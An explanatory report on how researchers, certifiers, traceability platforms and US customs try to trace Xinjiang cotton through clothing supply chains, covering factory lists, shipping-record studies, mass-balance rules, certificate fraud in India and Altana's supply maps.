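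The column for processing facilities covers places that dye, launder, print or treat clothes, according to Sustainable Brands' *Fashion Transparency Index Reveals Even Top Brands Lagging in Supply Chain Transparency*. Some of these are subcontractors of the sewing factory. The column therefore doesn't show how many brands name their mills. The share of brands that name their spinners, the companies that know which bales went into the yarn, is probably lower. In 2019 Human Rights Watch gave Arcadia, C&A, H&M, Levi Strauss and Patagonia as examples of companies that published some information about spinning or textile mills.

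Most factory lists uploaded in 2026 still do not explicitly go beyond the first tier. Open Supply Hub's *New Supply Chain Data in OS Hub* (2026), an update from a public database of factories, names 14 companies that shared first-tier lists, or lists with no stated tier, in April. Only four shared anything explicitly beyond the first tier. The 14 include Mango and Ralph Lauren, which had published nothing as late as 2019.

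### How people use a list

Suppose a factory in Dhaka locks its fire exits during shifts, and a union has complained to the managers but nothing has changed. The union can look the factory up in published supplier lists, find that four brands name it, and write to all four. Unlike the union, each brand can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. The brands can't easily deny a relationship they have published, and they can press the factory together. Before such lists existed, advocates had to hunt for clothing labels after disasters to identify the brands. They did this at Rana Plaza and after two earlier factory fires in Pakistan and Bangladesh that killed more than 350 workers.

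Some of the earliest lists came from this kind of pressure. Nike first disclosed factories that made clothes for American universities after a student campaign. The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour-monitoring organisation, now runs a database of such factories. More than 150 universities and colleges require companies that make goods bearing the institution's name to disclose their suppliers. This requirement covers over 2,500 companies.

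Lists have also helped researchers to question claims about cotton. Murphy (2021), in *Laundering Cotton*, linked well-known brands to Chinese textile companies that had bought cotton from Xinjiang. The research team at Sheffield Hallam University in England asked the brands for comment and compared some of their replies with the lists they had published. *Laundering Cotton Annex D* (2022), which reprints the correspondence, records three such cases:

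- Fast Retailing, the owner of Uniqlo, replied that it had no partner factories in Xinjiang and pointed to its published list. The team found Luthai, one of the Chinese companies in the study, among the core fabric mills on it.
- The British supermarket Asda had not featured in the study but volunteered a reply. The team found four companies from the study on the supplier list for its clothing brand, George. Asda answered that it had moved away from three factories earlier that year after a different report, and that it was starting to have products tested. It did not discuss the four companies individually.
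- Tesco had sent a link to a list from 2018. When the team asked a further question, Tesco supplied its 2021 list and said that it no longer traded with any supplier called Luthai.

In each case the list let an outsider ask a precise question that the company could otherwise have avoided. The Tesco exchange also shows that an old list can mislead.

Human Rights Watch argues that published lists let workers and unions alert a brand to abuses sooner. That is plausible, but its two counts don't show whether lists improve working conditions, because they measure how much companies publish rather than wages, hours or safety. A direct test would measure conditions at factories before and after brands named them, and compare the changes with those at similar factories that no brand had named.

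### Why some companies refuse

The usual objection to publishing is that a rival could place orders with the same factories, perhaps crowding out the company that found them. Esprit, a German clothing company, conceded that disclosure was uncomfortable for many companies but said that "the time has come to do it". Some companies also argued that competition law prevented them from publishing. The coalition answers both objections by pointing out that many competitors already publish. This is a good answer to the legal objection, since dozens of companies publish, but a weaker one to the commercial objection, because the brands that volunteered may have been those with the least to lose.

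Small companies have a better case. According to the German partnership, they feared losing good suppliers to larger competitors, who can offer bigger orders. Human Rights Watch knew of no published research showing that this had happened, and pointed to the Worker Rights Consortium's database, where most of the companies are small and some take in less than $300,000 a year. The database is more persuasive than the example of Nike or H&M, because the universities require all their licensees to disclose, including any that would rather not. It suggests that small firms can cope with disclosure, though some may still have lost a factory to a larger buyer.

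Buying agents, who find factories on a brand's behalf, worry that a brand that knows the factory will order from it directly. They may well be right, but the brand would then save the agent's fee, so this is an odd reason for a brand to give for not publishing its factory list. Aldi South, Clarks and Lidl all buy through intermediaries and still publish theirs.

The work needed to publish a list depends on how much a company already knows about its suppliers. A brand that orders directly from 50 sewing factories should have most of the five fields in its own records. A brand that buys through agents, or that also wants to name its spinners, first has to find out who those suppliers are, which takes much more work.

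### What a list leaves out

Companies write their own lists and decide what counts as a supplier. In 2017 Puma's list covered "core suppliers" that accounted for 80 per cent of its business volume, but left out their subcontractors. Fast Retailing's list covered 80 per cent of Uniqlo's orders. Mizuno, a Japanese sportswear company, named 125 of its 464 first-tier suppliers.

For example, the clothing company Guess replied to Murphy's team that none of the companies on its public list of "key strategic vendors" appeared in the study. In the same letter, it acknowledged active business with Zodiac Clothing, which did appear in the study. Zodiac accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of Guess's business, so it was reasonable to leave it off a list of key vendors, but anyone relying on that list would have missed it.

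Unauthorised subcontractors are a bigger gap, because the pledge covers only authorised sites and a brand cannot name a workshop that its factory uses in secret. Inspectors are also least likely to visit these workshops.

A list does not connect a product to a factory either. If a brand names 30 factories in Bangladesh, a shirt labelled "Made in Bangladesh" could have come from any of them. Columbia Sportswear prints a factory number on its labels and publishes the same number in its list, so a customer can find out which factory sewed a particular jacket, though not who made the fabric.

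Most brands publish only their current suppliers. A shirt in a shop may be a year old, and the brand may have since dropped the factory that made it. Human Rights Watch therefore wants companies to keep historical data available.

### Matching factories across lists

Open Supply Hub, a non-profit database that began as the Open Apparel Registry, combines hundreds of separate factory lists, so a union can find out which brands use a factory without searching each list. It now covers over a million production locations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open Supply Hub*.

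The main difficulty is recognising the same factory in different lists, because brands spell names and addresses differently. Luthai, for example, also appears as Lutai and Lu Thai. When a brand uploads a list, software separates each entry into country, name and address and uses Google's mapping service to locate it. An algorithm then compares the entry with those already in the database. Open Supply Hub's *A free universal ID matching algorithm* gives the thresholds:

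- If the algorithm is more than 80 per cent confident of a match, it merges the two entries.
- If it is less than 50 per cent confident, it creates a new profile.
- Between 50 and 80 per cent, a member of staff decides.

Each location receives a 15-character code, such as CN2019067NZ95AM. The first two letters stand for China, and the next seven digits mean that the database assigned the code on the 67th day of 2019. The next five characters are random, and the last is a check digit, calculated from the others to reveal typing errors. Two companies that use the same code can be sure they mean the same place even if they write its name differently.

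If the matching software wrongly merges two factories, a union may accuse a brand that has never bought from the factory in question. If it wrongly splits one factory into two, the union finds only some of the brands that buy from it and may never notice the others. Users can report duplicate profiles, which staff merge if they agree.

Matching does not make the original lists more complete. Open Supply Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a contributor may upload as much or as little as it likes and need not update it on any schedule. Only a factory's name, address and country are compulsory. A brand can also remove its link to a factory, which leaves the factory in the database without the brand's name beside it. A union investigating an accident from the previous year could therefore find the factory but not the brand that was linked to it.

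Open Supply Hub's staff also upload lists that brands have published on their own websites, and mark them "Public List". Owners or senior managers can claim a factory's profile and submit their own data. They had done so for more than 3,730 locations, according to Open Supply Hub's July 2026 update. That is well under 1 per cent of the database.

### From Xinjiang to the brand in three steps

Murphy wrote *Laundering Cotton* with a team, most of whom chose to stay anonymous. They started from trade data showing that direct shipments of cotton goods from Xinjiang to the United States had almost stopped within two years, even though the region grew most of China's cotton. The cotton had to be leaving by another route. Between 2016 and 2019, six destinations, led by Bangladesh and Vietnam, took more than half of China's exports of raw cotton, yarn, thread and fabric, while the United States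 took less than 2 per cent.

The team first linked Xinjiang to five textile companies elsewhere in China: Huafu, Jiangsu Lianfa, Luthai, Texhong and Weiqiao. All five had bought cotton from Xinjiang and appeared in the available shipping data, so they are not a random sample of the industry. The evidence for the links came from company reports, websites and Chinese state media, and some of it was much stronger than the rest.

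Huafu's website described 8 million mu (over 5,000 square kilometres) of cotton fields in Xinjiang. In 2020 the company also received more than 80 million yuan in government subsidies for moving cotton out of the region. Weiqiao had no subsidiary there, but the case against it included a 2015 interview in which its chairman said that a third of its cotton came from Xinjiang. It also included a 2021 statement by an official of the provincial textile association that Weiqiao was among the largest users of Xinjiang cotton in Shandong.

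Luthai sold its majority stake in a Xinjiang subsidiary in August 2020 to the man who already managed it. Luthai's 2020 accounts still show over 4 million yuan in subsidies for transporting cotton yarn, down from over 11 million in 2019. Murphy concluded that Luthai was very likely still buying from the region. That may be right, but some of the 2020 subsidies could be for yarn transported before the sale.

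For the second step, the team looked for foreign companies that bought yarn or fabric from these five. They searched bills of lading, the same kind of record the German reporters used to choose clothes for testing. The records came from Panjiva, a commercial database that covered 19 countries and about 40 per cent of world merchandise trade by value. China no longer publishes its shipping records, so the team could see a Chinese export only if the importing country released its own data.

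Indonesia, Vietnam and India stand out as destinations for the five companies' goods, but Murphy warns that this pattern depends on which countries share records. Bangladesh is not among the three, though it bought more raw and semi-finished cotton from China than any other country.

The third step followed the foreign manufacturers' own exports to brands. Where possible, the team matched the composition of a fabric with that of garments that left the same factory in the following months. They then looked up the style number from the shipping record on a retailer's website. In total they identified 53 intermediary manufacturers in ten countries, which supplied 103 brands. They worked through one example for each Chinese company:

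| Chinese company | Manufacturer | Product | Connection in the shipping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu Lianfa | Eam Maliban | Banana Republic trousers | Sole recorded source of that fabric |
| Luthai | Starpia | Uniqlo shorts | Apparently the sole source of that fabric |
| Texhong, through its subsidiary Winnitex | Andalan Mandiri Busana | J. Crew trousers | Over 40% of shipments of that fabric |
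| Huafu | Hela Intimates, through New Lanka Trading | Tommy Hilfiger T-shirt | New Lanka supplied 22% of Hela's cotton fabric |
| Weiqiao | Yunus Textile | Royale Linens sheets | 48% of Yunus's imported cotton yarn and fabric |

Lianfa supplied only about 1 per cent of the cotton shipments that reached Eam Maliban, a factory in Sri Lanka. But the trousers were 59 per cent cotton, 39 per cent polyester and 2 per cent elastane, and all three recorded shipments of fabric with that composition came from Lianfa. The unusual blend makes this link much stronger than the one to the Tommy Hilfiger T-shirt. The T-shirt was pure cotton, as many are, and its route passed through one more company. Yunus, in Pakistan, also spins its own yarn, so the sheets may have contained nothing from Weiqiao.

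### What the companies replied

By October 2022, two of the five Chinese companies had answered, as had five intermediary manufacturers and 20 of the companies behind the named brands. Most described a policy against forced labour, and some gave details relevant to the findings.

Lianfa wrote that the cotton and yarn for its export business came mainly from abroad, including the United States, India and Brazil. Texhong said that it had sold its Xinjiang plant in November 2021 and that more than 70 per cent of its cotton came from outside China. It also said that Winnitex made its own purchasing decisions and used no Chinese cotton. Murphy's team found no public evidence to support or refute the claims about the plant's sale or Winnitex's sourcing.

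Several brands explained that they choose the fabric themselves, a practice known as nomination. Everlane, an American brand, tells the manufacturer Hirdaramani which mill to buy from, which fabric to order and how much to use. Everlane wrote that Hirdaramani might buy from Winnitex for other customers, but not for Everlane. Marc O'Polo said that its clothes from the Indian manufacturer Aditya Birla used fabric from Indian mills. Aditya Birla separately denied buying Luthai fabric for any of the foreign brands that the study had connected with it.

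This is a serious answer, because a factory with twenty customers can keep their fabrics apart. But it shows only what the brand ordered, and the brand still needs a way to check that the factory did not substitute another fabric when the right one arrived late.

Nomination can also let brands and manufacturers each pass responsibility for checking the cotton to the other. Two manufacturers, Eratex Djaja and Citra Abadi Sejati, sent almost identical letters confirming that they bought from Winnitex. They said their customers had nominated the mills, required them to use those mills, and approved the mills after due diligence. The manufacturers themselves relied on the mills' declarations that they used no Xinjiang cotton. Brands that rely on their manufacturers' assurances may therefore be relying on the mill's word about its own cotton.

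Brandix, a large clothing manufacturer in Sri Lanka, asked three of its fabric suppliers about Huafu and Weiqiao and passed on their answers. Ocean Lanka certified that it had no dealings with either company. Hayleys said its last purchase from Huafu had been a sample quantity in May 2020. Teejay said it had moved away from Chinese yarn starting in September 2020.

Murphy replied with spreadsheets of bills of lading from Sri Lankan government records. They showed Ocean Lanka receiving constant shipments from both Huafu and Weiqiao, and Teejay still buying directly from Huafu. Hayleys' most recent direct shipment from Huafu was in February 2021, nine months after the date it had given Brandix. Brandix also owned part of Ocean Lanka, so it had better access than most customers to the company's purchase records.

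Even here, identifying the companies was difficult. The shipping records also used the name New Lanka Trading, which Brandix said it had never dealt with. Murphy thought that New Lanka and Ocean Lanka were the same company, but their addresses were in different blocks of the same industrial zone. Murphy explained that the records gave the address of another of Ocean Lanka's owners.

The bills of lading contradict what the suppliers said about their purchases, but not everything that Brandix said. Teejay had also assured Brandix that the fabric it made for Brandix contained no Chinese yarn, and a mill that buys from Huafu could still make some fabric without Huafu's yarn.

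### Why a link between companies is not proof about a garment

Murphy acknowledges that the records cannot establish with certainty that any particular brand receives Xinjiang cotton. The J. Crew trousers show why. Winnitex accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the recorded shipments of that fabric to the factory. If the factory drew on its suppliers in proportion to those shipments, then

chance of Xinjiang cotton in a pair = 0.4 × share of Winnitex's fabric that contains any

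assuming that the other suppliers used none. If half of Winnitex's fabric contained some Xinjiang cotton, the chance would be 20 per cent. If Texhong is right about Winnitex, it would be zero. The shipping records supply the first number and contain nothing about the second. For the Banana Republic trousers the first number is close to one, but the second is just as uncertain, because Lianfa could have made the fabric from American or Brazilian cotton.

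Fibre tests offer some indirect support. Murphy linked Adidas, Hugo Boss, Jack Wolfskin and Tom Tailor, among other brands, to the five companies. Six months later, the laboratory Agroisolab reported that clothes from all four appeared to contain Xinjiang cotton. But the reporters who commissioned the tests had also used shipping records to choose some of the clothes, and nobody matched the tested garments with the shipments in Murphy's study.

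Researchers can also make mistakes in assembling such chains, and a mistaken link near the start implicates every brand after it. *Tailoring Responsibility*, a later report on clothing sold in Europe from Murphy's research centre, the Helena Kennedy Centre, wrongly included some companies and, through them, their customers. The centre removed them and apologised.

The centre has tried to trace cotton within China, which foreign customs records do not cover. Another of its reports, *Until Nothing Is Left*, used online wholesale sites to map places elsewhere in China that received cotton from the Bingtuan, Xinjiang's paramilitary organisation, in the first half of 2022. According to Apparel Insider, the researchers noted that much more cotton never appears on those sites. Such records can show that a mill received Xinjiang bales, but not whether those bales went into the fabric for a particular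 pair of trousers.

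## Traceability platforms and the records they depend on

Traceability platforms try to connect the cotton a mill buys with the cloth it sells. On a declaration-based platform, suppliers enter their own purchases and sales. An inference-based platform works out who supplies whom from customs, shipping and company records, much as Murphy's team did by hand. Inference doesn't need the mill's cooperation, but shipping records don't show what happens inside the mill. Declarations can cover that, if the mill tells the truth.

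### How a sale enters the records

The Better Cotton Initiative (BCI) runs the world's largest sustainability programme for cotton and requires companies to record every trade in BCI cotton on its own platform. Its *BCI Chain of Custody Standard* (2026) sets out the steps to follow when a gin sells bales to a spinner.

When a farmer delivers seed cotton, the gin weighs it and gives the farmer a receipt. If the cotton comes through a middleman, the gin must get the middleman's purchase records, including the farmer's name or code, the date and the volume. The gin marks each bale with its own identity, a batch reference and a sign that it is BCI cotton. It then enters the sale on the platform and uploads a document, such as an invoice, listing the customer, product, quantity and shipment date. The spinner receives matching paperwork and later records how much cotton went into production and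 how much yarn came out.

Certification bodies audit the companies, which must keep purchase, stock and production records for at least three years. In the main comparison, each site must show once a year that its output quantity is compatible with its input quantity, after allowing for stocks and waste.

TextileGenesis, a platform owned by the French company Lectra, tracks fibre with digital tokens called Fibercoins. Its founder explains in Fashion for Good's *In Conversation with TextileGenesis* that each kilogram of fibre receives one token at the point of origin. A producer that sells 60,000 kilograms to a spinner passes on 60,000 tokens. If the spinner loses 15 per cent of the fibre as waste, it can pass 51,000 tokens to the fabric mill. The spinner cannot give the same token to two customers, which prevents double-counting, as Apparel Views' *From textile waste to finished garments*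 notes. The tokens limit how much certified cloth the fabric mill can sell, so the mill has a reason to compare them with the delivery.

Oritain tests yarn and fabric from members of the US Cotton Trust Protocol, which has used TextileGenesis's technology for its records. TrusTrace, a Swedish competitor of TextileGenesis, collects purchase orders, certificates and other documents from suppliers. All these systems start with an entry by a company that wants to sell the cotton.

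### Segregation, mass balance and a spinner with 100 tonnes

The rules on mixing determine what fibre a product sold as certified may contain. Identity preservation keeps cotton from a single known source, such as one farm, apart from all other cotton up to the finished product. Segregation keeps certified cotton apart from other cotton but lets a mill combine certified cotton from many farms. Mass balance lets certified and other fibre mix, and uses bookkeeping to limit how much output a company may sell as certified. A company may even substitute one fibre for the other, according to Better Cotton's *Transition FAQs for Suppliers and Members* (2023).

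BCI offers mass balance and two versions of segregation, one for cotton from a single country and one for cotton from several. It also offers controlled blending, in which a mill mixes certified cotton with other cotton in known proportions and states the percentage. It does not offer identity preservation.

Suppose a spinner buys 60 tonnes of certified cotton and 40 tonnes of other cotton, and loses 15 per cent as waste. It produces 85 tonnes of yarn. The amount it may sell as certified under mass balance is

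60 × (1 − 0.15) = 51 tonnes

The same purchases lead to different claims under each rule:

| Rule | What the spinner may sell | Certified cotton in that yarn |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | 51 tonnes as certified | 100% |
| Controlled blending | 85 tonnes as 60% certified | 60% |
| Mass balance | 51 tonnes as certified | Any share, possibly none in a given order |

If the spinner blends all its bales evenly, every spool is 60 per cent certified cotton. Mass balance still lets it sell 51 tonnes as certified and the other 34 tonnes, which are physically identical, as ordinary yarn. If the uncertified bales came from Xinjiang, the yarn sold as certified would contain about 20 tonnes of Xinjiang fibre, and the mass-balance accounts would still be correct. A brand therefore cannot use a mass-balance purchase to support the claim "no Xinjiang cotton".

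Controlled blending has a similar gap. In the standard's example, a yarn contains 70 per cent BCI cotton from Mozambique and Pakistan and 30 per cent other cotton, and the label covers the origin of only the 70 per cent.

Under mass balance, the customer's money supports farmers who follow BCI's rules, and the mill doesn't need separate storage and production runs. The system was never meant to trace fibre. The World Economic Forum (2022) compares it to the market for green energy, in which a household can pay for wind power although the grid delivers the same electricity to everyone. A company may convert physical BCI cotton into mass-balance credits but can't convert them back, because fibre can't be identified from the books once a mill has mixed it.

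A volume check compares certified sales with the 51-tonne limit. If the spinner sells 60 tonnes as certified, the check shows an excess of nine tonnes. The limit depends on the reported waste rate, so a spinner that reports 10 per cent waste instead of its real 15 per cent raises its limit to 54 tonnes. BCI and the certification bodies can require a company to investigate when its conversion rate falls outside the expected range, but a slightly exaggerated rate may stay within it.

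Now suppose the spinner has promised segregated yarn, which should contain only certified cotton. It delivers 51 tonnes, but spins 34 of them from the uncertified bales and sells 34 tonnes of yarn made from certified cotton as ordinary yarn. The volume check doesn't detect the swap because the two quantities are equal, so the accounts still show 60 tonnes of certified cotton bought and 51 tonnes of certified yarn sold.

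The spinner might make the swap because the right bales arrived late, or because another customer would pay more for the certified yarn under a different programme. BCI forbids companies from claiming the same cotton under two programmes, but the second sale would not appear in its own accounts. An origin test could detect the swap only if the two cottons had clearly different isotope values.

### What a blockchain adds

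TextileGenesis keeps its tokens on a blockchain, a shared record designed to make old entries hard to change. The software groups entries into blocks, and each block contains a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous block. If somebody later changes an entry, the hash of its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Anyone with an earlier copy can detect the change. A company that controlled every copy could recalculate all the later hashes, so the protection depends on independent parties holding copies.

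This is useful in a dispute because a spinner cannot quietly change the entry for yarn it sold last year to match what it tells customs officers. The business school INSEAD describes a pilot in which companies used TextileGenesis's blockchain to record each stage from raw material, supplied by the fibre producer Lenzing, to finished garment. Customers could scan a tag on the garment with a smartphone.

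A blockchain does not ensure that its first entry is true. If a gin registers 60 tonnes of ordinary cotton as organic, it receives 60,000 tokens. After spinning, 51,000 of them pass to the fabric mill with a complete and unaltered history. Every volume check will balance, and the false claim can persist even if every later company acts honestly.

Circle Economy's *Viscose Traceability Pilot From TextileGenesis Platform* reports that a trial with viscose, a fibre made from wood pulp, also needed real-time transactions, common data formats and forensic auditing. Real-time entry helps because a supplier that fills in its records months later can choose figures to match what it has already sold. Of the three, only auditing could expose a false first entry.

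### Forged certificates for organic cotton in India

India's organic cotton trade shows what can happen when the first record is false. The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) covers processing from the gin onwards and relies on other bodies to certify the farms. In India, the government's export authority, APEDA, supervises farm certification. A transaction certificate for each sale lists the buyer, seller, volume and transport details.

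In October 2020, GOTS (2020) announced that its auditors had found forged certificates for raw cotton. The fraudsters had copied APEDA's template and added QR codes. Buyers who scanned a code reached a cloned version of APEDA's website, which showed the certificate as genuine. The forgeries covered 20,000 tonnes, about a sixth of India's organic cotton output according to DFU Publications' *The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS)*.

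A careful buyer could have checked the certificate and still been deceived, because the forger had supplied both the certificate and the QR code for checking it. Going directly to APEDA's real website would have been safer. GOTS banned 11 companies, ended its contract with one certification body and had certifiers cancel every later certificate that relied on a forged one. It also began doing its own checks of all certificates for incoming organic raw material.

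Some fraud involved fictitious deliveries. GOTS's *Certification Bans* (2024) lists several companies that falsified transport documents and could not prove that any goods had moved. In two Indian cases, the sellers named different trading companies in Qingdao, China, as their buyers. A certification body found that the two buyers shared an address and that documents in both cases carried the same company seals. It concluded that the buyers were one company and suspected that company of involvement in the fraud. A platform that asks the buyer to confirm each sale offers little protection when buyer and seller are working together.

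In October 2024, GOTS banned five more Indian companies. Four had used fake shipping companies to document deliveries that never happened, according to texfash's *Global Organic Textiles Standards Bans 5 Indian Firms for Faking Documents*. Investigators also found another QR code that led to a spoofed verification site. The forgeries may have predated GOTS's stricter checks, since none of the five companies held a current certificate.

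A genuine certificate can also contain false information. In a 2022 New York Times investigation, republished as Jordan News' *That organic cotton T-shirt may not be as organic as you think*, people who grow, process and buy Indian organic cotton said much of the recent growth in production was fake. Reported production had risen 48 per cent in a year. Brands relied on stamps of approval from outside organisations, which relied on opaque local inspection.

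Later audits gave some support to these complaints. *Fake Groups of Organic Cotton Growers in Madhya Pradesh* (2024), the Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry's answer to a parliamentary question, says that unannounced audits in July and August 2024 found severe breaches of the rules. The authorities suspended one certification body for a year, expelled a group of growers from the scheme and filed a criminal complaint against the group's manager. Two years earlier, they had suspended two certification bodies and terminated two others over irregularities in certifying organic products, including cotton. The 2024 audits followed media reports, so the scheme's routine annual audits had apparently not exposed the problem.

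Apparel Resources reports a related dispute in the state of Odisha, where companies allegedly used the names of real cotton farmers without proper consent to pass off ordinary cotton as organic. APEDA and the state's certification agency opened inquiries. In July 2025, APEDA (2025) rejected allegations about organic cotton certification as unfounded, and pointed out that independent bodies carry out the certification and that the European Commission and Switzerland recognise it. APEDA's account fairly describes how the scheme should work, but the 2024 audits had found severe breaches by people working within it.

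GOTS had already announced stricter checks closer to the farm in November 2022. Home Textiles Today's *GOTS cracking down on fraud at fiber gins with stiff new requirements* (2022) describes a compulsory registry of farms and gins that includes farm yields, starting in India. Suppose a group of growers has 1,000 hectares and produces half a tonne of fibre per hectare. The registry should flag certificates for 700 tonnes, because the land can supply only 500. But if the group has listed farmers who never agreed to join, its recorded area rises, and so does the amount it can sell.

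Gins must also send samples from every incoming lot of organic cotton for genetic modification testing, according to Oregon Tilth's *GOTS v7.0 Countdown*. GOTS bans genetically modified cotton, so the test can catch the fraud described in the parliamentary question, in which exporters sell modified Bt cotton as organic. It would not catch unmodified cotton sprayed with banned pesticides.

Satellites offer another check that does not depend on the seller's word. GOTS and the AI company Marple analysed satellite images of 2.7 million square kilometres of India, and reported 97 per cent accuracy in identifying cotton fields and more than 80 per cent in telling whether they were organic. An error rate of up to one in five is too high to condemn a particular farm on the images, but they could help inspectors decide which farms to visit first.

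Some projects combine platform records with physical tests. texfash's *Recover And Textilegenesis Launch Pilot to Verify Supply Chain Integrity* describes a plan to link tokens for recycled cotton to audits that use physical tracers. The European Space Agency supported a proof of concept for organic cotton that combined satellite monitoring, isotope tests of cotton and soil, and blockchain records. The most informative result from such projects would be how often test results differ from the records in randomly chosen lots, because a brand could then estimate how reliable the records are on their own.

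### How Altana infers supply links

Altana, an American company, maps world trade mostly without asking suppliers for information. It uses customs records from outside China, bills of lading, shipping data and company registries, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Suppose a Chinese mill ships fabric to a sewing factory in Sri Lanka, and the factory ships shirts to an American importer. Each shipment has a bill of lading. A company registry shows that the mill's parent also owns a gin in Xinjiang. Software can match the names and connect the gin to the importer, although no company has declared the whole chain. Customs officers can then compare the inferred chain with the origin the importer declares. The companies don't have to confirm these links, so a mistaken match can remain until an officer or importer checks it.

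Errors build up along the chain. There are four links from the importer back through the sewing factory, fabric mill and spinner to the gin. If each inferred link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is right is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. The 90 per cent is only an illustration. Even a correct chain connects companies rather than fibre.

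Some Chinese records have also become harder to obtain. Steptoe notes that Chinese providers stopped supplying some ship-tracking data to foreign users in late 2021, and that the number of available signals in Chinese waters reportedly fell by 45 to 90 per cent. In 2023, Chinese company databases restricted foreign access to information about who owns and controls businesses, which can reveal that a mill outside Xinjiang belongs to a group with a gin in the region. China has since put Altana on a sanctions list, but a ban on dealing with the company does not stop it from using other countries' records.

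Altana (2025) says its network contains 140 million connections between buyers and suppliers. An outsider can't judge the network's accuracy from this figure without also knowing how many of the connections are correct and how many real ones are missing.

### Altana's work for US customs

US customs is one of Altana's most important clients. S&P Global (2025) reports that new trade rules burden customs agencies, most of which cannot effectively check the components and suppliers in complex supply chains. Without help, an officer who inspects a shirt at the port is unlikely to find out who spun its yarn.

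Customs and Altana began working together in 2022. A contract the following year was worth $2.85 million for the first year and nearly $10 million over three years, according to Axios' *AI startup Altana wins DHS contract* (2023). It gave customs staff across the country access to Atlas, Altana's supply-chain map, partly to enforce the law on Xinjiang goods. In October 2025, customs signed a two-year contract to test Altana's AI platform, according to Axios' *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement* (2025). The first phase was to screen hundreds of millions of current and historical transaction entries. The test also covers AI agents that flag possible errors, such as a false country of origin.

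*A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026), an article hostile to Altana in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites US government records of another contract in July 2026. The United States committed nearly $7.5 million to a forced-labour tool and trade-compliance software until June 2029.

Repeat contracts suggest that customs officials find the map useful, and it can be useful even if some links are wrong. An officer with thousands of shipments to choose from can use an uncertain link to decide which one to inspect. Customs uses Altana's product alongside its own tools and other commercial ones, according to HigherGov's *Trade Enforcement Tool for U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. But if a wrong link leads officers to detain goods, the importer may have to document the whole chain to get them released.

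### Product passports

Altana and US customs are also testing a product passport, a digital record of how a product moves from raw materials to finished goods. The passport adds suppliers' declarations to a platform otherwise built on inference. According to Altana's *Product Passports*, suppliers contribute information on the platform before the importer shares the passport with customs. Officials review it, resolve any problems with the importer and approve it before the goods arrive. The importer can then cite the passport's number in customs filings for later shipments of the same product. When Altana announced the pilot in October 2025, it named the chemicals company BASF, the clothing retailer L.L. Bean and the shipping company Maersk as participants.

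Altana compares the passport to Global Entry, the American programme that speeds pre-screened travellers through border control. One weakness of the comparison is that a cotton product, unlike a traveller, can change after approval, because a spinner can use different bales in each laydown. In March, customs could approve a T-shirt made from Brazilian cotton, and by June the same style could contain Xinjiang cotton without any change in the named companies.

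Altana says customs can use AI to monitor supply networks continuously after approval. This might reveal a new supplier or an unusual shipment, but not that an approved spinner had switched to different bales from its own warehouse, unless the spinner recorded the change. Random origin tests on later shipments would be a better way to detect such a switch.

The passport is part of a wider test of business identifiers, which Food Safety Magazine reports will run until 23 February 2027. Customs wants to improve on its current manufacturer code, which companies derive from a name and address. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), several companies can share the same code, and a manufacturer's code can change. The test accepts four other identifiers, including Altana's. A better identifier would help customs distinguish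 one mill from another, but it would not help trace the cotton inside the mill.

In the same notice, published in September 2026, the agency invited comments on possible new disclosure rules for importers. It asked how businesses verify the accuracy of the data their tracing tools generate. It also asked what technology could verify the origin of raw materials and close the "visibility gap" between suppliers and the sources of those materials.

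## What changed after the findings, and what happened to the testers

Since the first findings of Xinjiang cotton in well-known brands' goods, US customs has stopped thousands of shipments and the US government has blacklisted more companies. China has responded by banning dealings with several of the organisations that supply the evidence. It is much less clear whether American shops now sell less Xinjiang cotton.

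### No comparable tests over time

US customs matched 15 per cent of the items it tested in 2022–23 to Xinjiang. Applied DNA and Stratum Reservoir reported 19 per cent for 2023–24, and The New York Times reported 80 per cent for the dolls in its sample in late 2025. The testers picked different goods in different ways, so the published tests do not show whether Xinjiang cotton is becoming rarer or more common in the United States, and the rising percentages are not evidence that the import ban is failing.

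To measure a trend, one laboratory would have to test the same kinds of product from the same retailers every year. Errors would matter less than in a single survey, because a constant rate of false positives raises every year's result by a similar amount. If the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same,

change in observed rate = change in true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, a true fall of 10 percentage points would show up as a fall of 8.5. The samples would not have to be enormous either. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs roughly

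n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

randomly chosen products in each round. For a fall from 19 to 10 per cent, n is about 240, less than a third of the 822 products in the 2023–24 survey.

### What customs stopped

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) has changed how it counts the shipments it stops under the UFLPA. Its updated public dashboard counts each import transaction as a shipment. In February 2026, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put the total since June 2022 at more than 18,000 shipments, about 7,325 of them in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). In July, another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), counted 17,651 detained shipments from the start of that fiscal year to April 2026. The second total nearly equals the first, even though it covers 19 months and the first covers about three and a half years. The new counting method probably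 explains much of the difference.

Customs denied entry to 10,959 of the 17,651 shipments, or 62 per cent. It had released the others or was still deciding.

The value of goods stopped by customs fell from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025, according to the American radio station WIXX (2026). Yet Troutman Pepper Locke's count of stopped shipments was more than 50 per cent higher in fiscal year 2025 than the year before. Officers were apparently stopping more shipments of much lower value. The 17,651 shipments in Holland & Knight's count were worth $294.76 million, an average of about $16,700 each.

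Clothing, footwear and textiles made up only $9.6 million of that, or about 3 per cent, while electronics accounted for 61 per cent. Holland & Knight's breakdown is by industry, so it does not show how many clothing shipments officers stopped because of an origin test.

The share of shipments that customs later releases also depends on the measure. By number, it averaged about 50 per cent before 2025 and about 35 per cent with 2025 included, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq. For fiscal year 2025 alone, Troutman Pepper Locke gives about 6.5 per cent. Customs may now be demanding better evidence, but a recent year also has more undecided cases, some of which may still end in release. By value, WIXX reports that customs has since released more than 79 per cent of the solar panels and other semiconductor goods it had halted, about $2.5 billion worth.

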